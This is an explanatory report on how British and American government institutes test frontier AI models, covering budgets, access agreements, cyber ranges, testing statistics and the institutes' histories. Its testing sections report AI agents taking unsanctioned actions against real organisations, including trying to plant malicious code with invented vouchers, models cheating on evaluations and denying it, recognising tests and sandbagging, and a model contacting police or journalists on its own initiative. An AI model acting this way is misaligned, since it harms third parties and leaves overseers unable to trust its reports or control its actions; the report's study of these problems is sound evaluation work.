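# Governments and Frontier AI Developers: State Capacity, National Advantage and Shared Safety

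## Why do governments depend on AI companies to understand AI?

A handful of private companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments buy these systems, write laws about them and worry about how hostile states or criminals might use them. But governments could not easily reproduce the systems themselves.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that the same system can write software, answer questions about viruses and draft letters. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. During training, specialised chips process enormous quantities of data while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the output is useful. Anyone who has the weights can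 run the model. Engineers do not choose the weights one by one, and even leading researchers cannot fully explain why a model produces a given answer, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A developer therefore learns what its own model can do largely by testing it, and outsiders without access to the model cannot run those tests.

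Assurance is evidence, checked by someone other than the developer, that a system is safe and secure enough for a stated use. For example, a model safe enough to summarise planning applications may not be safe enough to run in a water company's control room.

State capacity is a government's ability to learn what it needs to know, decide on it and carry the decision out. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, divides it into extractive capacity (raising money, data and other resources), coercive capacity, delivery capacity and informational capacity. Wang has in mind states that want AI industries of their own, and such states need capital early on. A state that must judge somebody else's model leans harder on information. There it helps to separate getting the facts from making sense of them, because a ministry can hold a developer's complete test results and employ nobody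 who can read them. That gives four parts, and Egan and colleagues supply an example for each:

- Getting information: in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that let the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine their models before public release.
- Analysing it: since early 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, has helped Anthropic assess whether its models pose nuclear risks.
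- Delivering services: in October 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that AI design tools could alter ricin and other toxins enough to slip past the software with which DNA-synthesis companies screen orders. The discovery protected nobody until patches reached those companies, and some fixes were still incomplete at the start of November.
- Compelling others: California's Senate Bill 53, a law of September 2025, obliges frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

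### From Los Alamos to the data centre

The US government paid for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and controlled who could read the results. Officials could ask people working on the government's behalf what a new weapon would do. The early internet also grew out of work at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Egan and colleagues contrast both histories with AI, which private companies have dominated since deep learning (training large artificial neural networks on data) took over the field.

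Much of the difference comes from who buys the technology. Unlike an atomic bomb, which has one lawful buyer, a model that writes code has millions. Their money, along with that of investors who expect more customers, pays for the next model without a vote in any legislature. The company holds the model's weights, employs the people who trained it, stores the results of their tests, and owns or rents the computing power. The United States houses about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, according to figures cited by Egan and colleagues, and private firms own almost 94 percent of that.

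Governments still hold nuclear weapons secrets, and they know things about foreign hackers and biological weapons programmes that no AI company does. But they lack a way to apply that knowledge to a model that runs on an AI company's computers.

### Seven minutes of spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of this goes into data centres and the chips inside them. The US government's testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, known until autumn 2026 as CAISI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November 2026 Associated Press report published in La Nación, put its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British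 counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, which it describes as money to maintain current operations.

The four companies together spend $10 million in a little over seven minutes and the equivalent of AISI's annual budget in about an hour. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that a bill in the House of Representatives would give the American centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The companies spend that much in about 73 minutes. Congress had not passed the bill by late November.

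These figures show who can afford to build a frontier model, but they are much weaker evidence of who can examine one. The equipment also serves cloud customers, search engines and advertising, as International Business Times Australia explains in *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, and the totals do not show what any company spends on studying the risks of its models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the four companies.

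An examiner also doesn't need to spend as much as the manufacturer. The US road safety agency, which the Associated Press uses as its comparison, crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and publishes the results, without owning a car factory. But anyone can buy a car, while an examiner can test an unreleased AI model only if the developer provides it, however large the examiner's budget.

The testing centres also hold only a small part of what the state knows. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. That sum covers all foreign and domestic intelligence, so it doesn't measure AI expertise, but it shows that the state, like the companies, has substantial money.

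### The developer knows first

Late access may handicap governments more than lack of money does. A developer's employees use a new model before any customer or official sees it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on how governments should prepare for far more powerful AI, cites engineers at some frontier companies who report that current models write a significant majority of the code for the next generation. So a model can have serious effects inside a company before it has a release date. If it fails a safety test or does something alarming there, the company's employees see it first, and officials find out when the company tells them, when a law forces it to, or when an employee talks.

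Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Winter and Bullock observe that a company could probably have legally released a similarly capable model without warning.

By late 2025, voluntary disclosure had filled part of the gap, but unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely gave the American and British testing bodies early access to their flagship models. Egan and colleagues found that the published documentation for Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government. Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report its systems' capabilities publicly. After releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took three weeks to publish a brief summary and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation.

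Candour can also hurt a company, because one that looks hard for problems and reports them may appear more dangerous than one that does neither. Anthropic drew criticism after disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, when testers urged it to take initiative, would often try to contact the police or journalists about serious misconduct by a user. Later tests found similar behaviour in several competitors' models, whose makers had not disclosed it. Egan and colleagues also mention a frontier developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

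A legal duty to report would narrow the gap between what AI companies and governments know, but it would not close it, because a company can report only what it has looked for and officials have to know enough to notice what is missing. The Biden administration proposed such a duty, covering internal safety tests and the protection of model weights, but the effort was abandoned after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. The companies asked for changes to the details and for secure handling of what they sent, but did not oppose the idea.

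### Close to the industry, and able to refuse it

The sociologist Peter Evans described the position such an official needs in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), which compared how South Korea, Brazil and India tried to develop computer industries. He argued that the agencies that did well combined two qualities that are in tension. Their officials were embedded in industry, with enough contacts to learn what was technically and commercially possible. Independent officials without such contacts issue instructions that make little sense to the people who must follow them. The successful agencies' officials were also autonomous, in that they belonged to a civil service with its own standards and careers and could refuse what a company asked for. Officials who have contacts but lack this independence end up serving the industry.

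Evans was writing about states that wanted an industry to grow, where officials and companies often shared a goal. Autonomy is harder to maintain when judging frontier models, since officials may have to conclude that a company should hold back a product it has spent heavily on. When Egan and colleagues wrote, the American centre depended on good relations with developers because everything it learned from them came voluntarily. It was embedded but had very little autonomy, and it was badly placed to deliver bad news because a displeased company could shut it out.

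Officials are also short of time, because technology often changes faster than laws and legal institutions can adapt. Scholars of technology regulation call this the pacing problem. Part of the difficulty is that AI progress is hard to forecast. In a survey that Egan and colleagues cite, most expert virologists expected that no AI model would surpass a top virology team until after 2030. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of experts on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and matched the strongest virologists. The test was written and did not measure performance in a laboratory, but a government that had planned around the experts' forecast would have been years late.

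Statutes also become outdated quickly. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, so it would have fallen below the threshold. Winter and Bullock conclude that legislatures should let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition. This is sensible, but the agency would need staff who know which models are at the frontier. Recruiting them and setting up secure testing takes years, which is why the essay urges governments to build expertise now and mostly hold off on binding restrictions.

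### Could courts and insurers do the job?

Some people doubt that the state needs much technical expertise. If victims can sue over damage caused by a model, the company responsible has a reason to prevent it. Its insurer, who would have to pay the claim, can send examiners and charge careless firms more. Business customers will avoid a supplier with a bad record. On this view, the state needs competent judges but few AI specialists. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer defends a related position, "permissionless innovation", under which government enforces existing law and helps industry regulate itself through voluntary standards.

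The history of nuclear power gives this some support. The United States approved no new reactors for more than thirty years after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, although Three Mile Island killed nobody. Winter and Bullock reject a wholly hands-off approach to AI, but they think regulatory barriers to nuclear energy have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. And the courts may well be enough for many everyday harms. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the victims can identify themselves, prove a loss and recover it from a solvent company.

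An AI company has too little financial incentive to prevent harms larger than its own worth, because it can lose no more than it owns. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe costing $2 trillion, and that its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million. A $1 billion precaution that removes the risk would therefore benefit the public but lose money for shareholders. Insurance does not solve this problem, because insurers cap what they will pay and have no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base a premium. Competition weakens the incentive further, since a company that delays a release to add protections may lose customers to one that does not.

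Companies also lack some knowledge that they cannot buy. To judge whether a model's answer about weapons is dangerous, they need to know which steps real weapon-builders fail at, and governments keep much of that secret. An insurer's examiner without a security clearance would have the same problem. This is the most persuasive part of the case for public expertise, but it applies only to cyberattacks, weapons and other threats to national security, and gives no reason for officials to master every use of AI. Winter and Bullock note that even the leading proposals for private regulation of AI rely on a competent public office to license and supervise the private regulators.

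Public expertise also carries risks. Officials with new powers may find excuses to use them, and a government might turn them on its political enemies. Winter and Bullock reply that a state can become good at testing models without acquiring sweeping emergency powers. American aviation is a partial precedent, because Congress abolished the board that controlled airlines' fares and routes but kept the safety regulator. The separation is harder to maintain with AI. Egan and colleagues want the government to see new capabilities early partly so that it can use them for national defence. An office that tests how well a model breaks into computers also learns something that the government's intelligence services may want to exploit.

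## How does a government test a model it does not own?

In spring 2026 Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. AISI wanted to know whether the model could break into a company's network without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives a fairly full account of the test, and AISI's later work covers the steps it omits.

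### Permission and access

AISI can test closed models before release only because developers agree. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that both companies would keep new models from the institute. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. By December AISI was publishing tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI, at least, had not denied it access.

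In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks participating developers to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The National Security Agency uses a secret test of cyber ability to pick those models.

The developer and the testers also have to settle what the testers may touch, which determines the questions they can answer:

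- Public interface: testers type in requests as a customer would. They can see whether the model refuses, but a refusal doesn't tell them what it could have done.
- A version without some safeguards: developers usually run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. For its cyber tests AISI gets them switched off, and OpenAI confirms this in its own account of the institute's work.
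- Internal reasoning: many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they act. It can reveal why a model did something. AISI lacked full access to it for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and had to leave both out of part of a study.
- Weights: with these, testers no longer need the developer, and can study the model's insides and train it further. Some companies publish them, so a government can test such "open-weight" models without asking anybody. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

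### From hidden flags to a whole company

AISI focuses on abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or working with dangerous chemicals or viruses. Its simplest cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at them.

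Each challenge tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attacker has to complete dozens of steps in sequence. So AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around a corporate network to complete control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. The model starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders.

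Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. AISI warned against treating this failure as reassuring, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial part.

### Making the model try its hardest

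To learn what a model could do for an attacker, testers have to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. The result depends heavily on the computing budget. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI later found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move, so a low score may reflect either a weak model or too small a budget.

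A capable attacker also has an internet connection, so AISI gave its test agents one. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools.) In July 2026, some agents used that connection to take unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. Agents took 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

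AISI accepts part of the blame. Faulty instructions in some runs led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told them what they were allowed to do online. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. AISI has since studied the same kind of misconduct in simulations, where GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

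A model that tries very hard may also break the rules of the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that serves as a shortcut to the goal, such as looking up the answer or attacking the software that runs the test. AISI tested five models, and all five tried to cheat. Each model had 475 runs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating.

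An undetected cheat makes a model look more capable than it is. Reading transcripts to find cheating is slow, but AISI says its staff did this for its published results and that, to the best of their knowledge, no cheating went undetected. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman for the American centre, also discusses the problem. Cheating seriously disrupted an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit testing group.

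### Comparison with human experts

To make use of a result such as "the model solved 40 tasks", officials need to know how hard the tasks are for people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes one way to measure this. AISI timed experts as they attempted over a third of the tasks in a suite of short cyber problems, and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated how long a task can be, in expert time, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

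In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to tell by how much, because only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task.

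Testing for biological risks requires a different comparison, because the main worry is what a model adds to a person's own abilities. AISI compared non-experts using an AI model with others using only the internet. Those with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, and AISI tested this in a real laboratory. This kind of study is closer than a written exam to measuring what a government wants to know, but it requires volunteers, a laboratory and more time than a developer may allow before a release.

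### Three ranges in eight months

Anthropic later supplied a newer version of Mythos Preview, and by December AISI had tested models on a third range, called Zero Energy.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
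| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three finishes to six in ten attempts is weak evidence of improvement. If two versions of a model each had a 45 percent chance of finishing an attempt, their totals over ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time by luck alone. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which its predecessor had failed to complete, is better evidence.

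The December results don't have this problem. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with no intentionally planted way in. AISI spent five months on it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence advisory agency, helped review the design. The models had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

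The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, and one Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

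AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", in a post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The two statements are compatible because AISI was talking about the models, which might do better with more money, better tools or a human partner, and Haigh was talking about the defenders those models would face outside the laboratory.

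Some sceptics think people read too much into such scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records their observation that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair warning against treating a test score as a forecast of damage. But developers normally release such models with filters running, which may partly explain why no catastrophe followed.

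### Testing the safeguards

AISI also tests those safeguards. Its evaluation of GPT-5.5 covered them alongside the cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for defeating even the best-defended systems across many kinds of request. In July it published early lessons from testing the monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own models at work. Officials learn little from a single success against a safeguard, since a skilled team with enough time can apparently find one. They learn more from how much skill and time the team needed, and whether the developer's repair made the next attempt harder.

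Open-weight models are harder to protect because anyone can retrain them. In October AISI tested one proposed remedy, removing dangerous material from the training data, on protein-design models. It worked and left other abilities largely intact, but further training by a user might undo it. AISI also found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, even a perfect filter on a closed model would delay public access to an ability by only months.

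### DualChem, a test built by a contractor

Governments can share the work of writing tests with private companies. In February 2025 Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI models, and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISSI) announced a research partnership. Scale published the partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject, Scale worked with the centre on the research, and experts with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed the questions.

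DualChem has 600 deliberately ambiguous questions. One might concern a procedure that works equally well for making a useful substance or a dangerous one. Earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to spot. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67 percent. Their risk assessments often differed from the experts', and even when they identified a possible dual use, they mostly answered anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

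Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train on them, knowingly or not. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American centre, has a similar aim for its new evaluation platform. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models.

A DualChem score reflects a model's knowledge and which questions it will answer. It doesn't show how much better a novice would do with the model than with a search engine. Measuring that would require an experiment like AISI's. The arrangement also leaves the government dependent on a supplier with its own interests. Scale says it could repeat the exercise in any field officials care about, and that analysing the results and setting policy must remain the government's job. This division of work requires the centre to employ people who can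 judge whether the chemistry questions are good.

### Who hears the result

Testers who find a flaw in a safeguard usually need to tell the developer first, because publishing the flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as an ongoing voluntary collaboration, and both companies joined the investigation after the July incident.

AISI has not always named the models in its published results. In May 2024 it identified them by colours such as Red and Purple, according to the online reference Longterm Wiki. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 systems but aggregated the results to show broad trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. The published results of the 2026 cyber tests name each model and give its score. Anonymity probably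 made it easier for companies to cooperate, but it also meant that customers could not tell whether the product they were being offered had done badly.

### What fifty clean runs prove

A single success shows that a model can do something, but repeated failures only make it less likely that the model can, without proving that it can't.

Suppose testers run a model 50 times and it never does anything dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous behaviour were 5.8 percent, they would still get 50 clean runs about 5 percent of the time (0.942 to the 50th power is roughly 0.05). So they can say, with the usual 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 6 percent. Statisticians estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs, a shortcut called the rule of three. A model that misbehaves once in every 100 runs would pass the 50-run test about 60 percent of the time. If a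 million people each gave that model one task, it would misbehave about 10,000 times.

In the July incident, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in one of its 35 runs. If that was its true rate, AISI would have had about a 75% chance of seeing no unsanctioned action in only ten runs.

To lower the limit to one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean runs. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, they would cost about $500,000, which a government can afford. The bigger obstacle is reading 3,000 transcripts to check that the model neither cheated nor did anything alarming alongside the task.

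Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the runs are independent and resemble later use. Fifty attempts at one task reveal little about a different task, and an attacker will look for requests the testers didn't think of.

### A moving target

Limited testing time weakens the inference further. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, while the American order gives officials at most 30 days with a model. Officials must therefore prepare their tests before they receive the model, for abilities they have not yet seen. AISI built Zero Energy this way, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. Once every new model can solve a range, officials can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous.

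Some models also detect that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to conceal where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it, or underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside signs that the model recognised the tests. Bad behaviour may also be getting harder to catch. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible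 to monitor are weakening.

The model may also change after the test. In April, an official could have relied on Mythos Preview's failure to finish Cooling Tower, but by May a newer version under the same name had finished it. A company can also give a model new tools or let it work longer without changing its weights. Testers therefore need to record the version number and budget with each result, and somebody has to decide which changes call for a new test. Private auditors face the same difficulty.

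In a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November 2026, AISI's leaders warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some of these models may never reach the market. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI describe some unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones, according to an Axios report summarised in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. Pre-deployment testing is timed to the public launch, so if a company keeps a model for its own engineers, officials may never have a date on which to ask for it.

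## What have Britain and the United States built to test frontier AI?

Britain's AISI and the American centre now called CAISI both began in November 2023 as "AI Safety Institutes". Neither can order a company to do anything. By late 2026 AISI was publishing the scores of named models, while the American centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its assessments.

| | AISI | CAISSI |
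|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | Government decision, no act of Parliament | Government decision, no act of Congress |
| Annual budget | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million | $10 million, plus a loan that added about $5 million in fiscal 2026 |
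| Staff | More than three times the American number | Less than a third of the British number |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary | Voluntary, under agreements with five developers |
| Leadership | Interim director from September 2025, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Head of NIST, as acting director |
| Model assessments | Published, with models named | Not published since June 2026 |

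### Two institutes without a statute

Rishi Sunak's government set up an AI taskforce in 2023 and turned it into AISI at the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety that November. Ministers did not need legislation to do this, because AISI is part of their own department.

The American institute grew out of an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The Commerce Department placed it in NIST, an agency of about 3,400 people that develops measurements and technical standards. Its job was to assess risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring together a consortium, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. More than 200 universities, companies and other partners joined the consortium.

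In December 2023 leading members of the House science committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST's director raising concerns about the institute's plan to fund outside research. They could find no announced competition and no public explanation of how the institute would choose recipients. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Alarmed Over Lack of AI Grant Transparency* (2023) adds that the RAND Corporation was reportedly among the recipients, and that RAND staff had contributed heavily to Biden's order. NIST replied that it had not decided anything. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who signed the letter, later drafted the most generous of the bills to fund the centre.

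A government can set up an institute quickly without a statute, but it can redirect the institute just as easily. Donald Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 did not abolish the American institute. But because no law listed the institute's tasks, the new commerce secretary could replace them by issuing a press release. A British minister could do much the same to AISI.

### How AISI gained influence without powers

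Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares Britain's AISI with its American counterpart, CAISI, as they stood in mid-2026. AISI's influence comes partly from its money and staff and partly from its usefulness to developers. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, the tests it went through and its known risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This shows that AISI gives companies findings they can use before a release, which is a reason to invite it back. It doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing, because the developers write the cards themselves and CAISI may have reported findings privately.

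AISI also has people who can take its findings to those in charge. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The interim director who arrived in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. AISI also works with the NCSC, part of GCHQ. So when AISI finds that a model can break into a company, Leung already knows the evidence and can brief the prime minister, and the NCSC can use it to advise the companies at risk. AISI's work also informs the rules of regulators that do have legal powers.

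None of this obliges a developer to cooperate. Reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep new models from AISI came in September 2026, after almost three years of building these relationships. The ties are also partly personal. If Leung left either of her jobs, the link to the prime minister would depend on whoever replaced her.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the United States ought to be able to do what AISI does, since the leading companies are American. But copying the British arrangement may not work, because a British prime minister normally has a majority in Parliament and can promise AISI several years of funding. An American president has to ask Congress for money each year, and many White House advisers compete for his attention.

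### A new name and a new mission

The American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, according to the online wiki EA Crux Project. In November the institute and AISI published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The institute then came close to losing its staff, but it survived. In February 2025, after news that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST, Fortune (2025) judged that the institute was "effectively done for". On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission. He said that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute had never had the power to limit them.

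Much of the technical work stayed the same. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests for national security risks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick listing cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as "demonstrable risks". Britain's AISI tests for the same risks, and it had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name four months earlier.

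CAISI now served industry as its main point of contact in government. It would examine foreign AI systems for backdoors (hidden ways to get in or control them) and foreign influence, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American products. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that the new mission left out universities and civil society, but she traces the narrowing back to the Biden years. NIST proposed a working group on society and technology at its first workshop on the institute, in November 2023, and this later became a group on safety and security. Questions such as whether an AI system discriminates against job applicants were already receiving less attention before Trump returned.

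The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still gave the renamed centre, CAISI, much of the work of bringing experts into government, developing tests, following progress in the United States and abroad, and sharing what it learned. However, these are non-binding recommendations about what agencies "should" do.

### More access and less influence

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI covering testing before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit its new instructions. On paper, the centre could now examine models from five of the most important American developers, three more than under Biden.

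Yet in those same months the centre lost leaders, visibility and influence. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer links this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Mitchell, a White House correspondent for the conservative Daily Signal, withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the centre, so Burns may have stayed in another role. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason.

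Later in May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website describing the three new agreements, without explanation. In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while officials put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, describes a struggle inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see. In August members of Congress began asking why the reviews had stopped appearing, and in November publication had still not resumed. Some of the centre's work with others still became public, including the Kimi K3 assessment and the DualChem benchmark.

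The centre's findings counted for little in the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, imposed the export restrictions. Fall received a briefing on the technical evidence, and his staff seem to have tested the models only days before they went offline. But Transformer attributes the outcome mainly to a contest between people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles.

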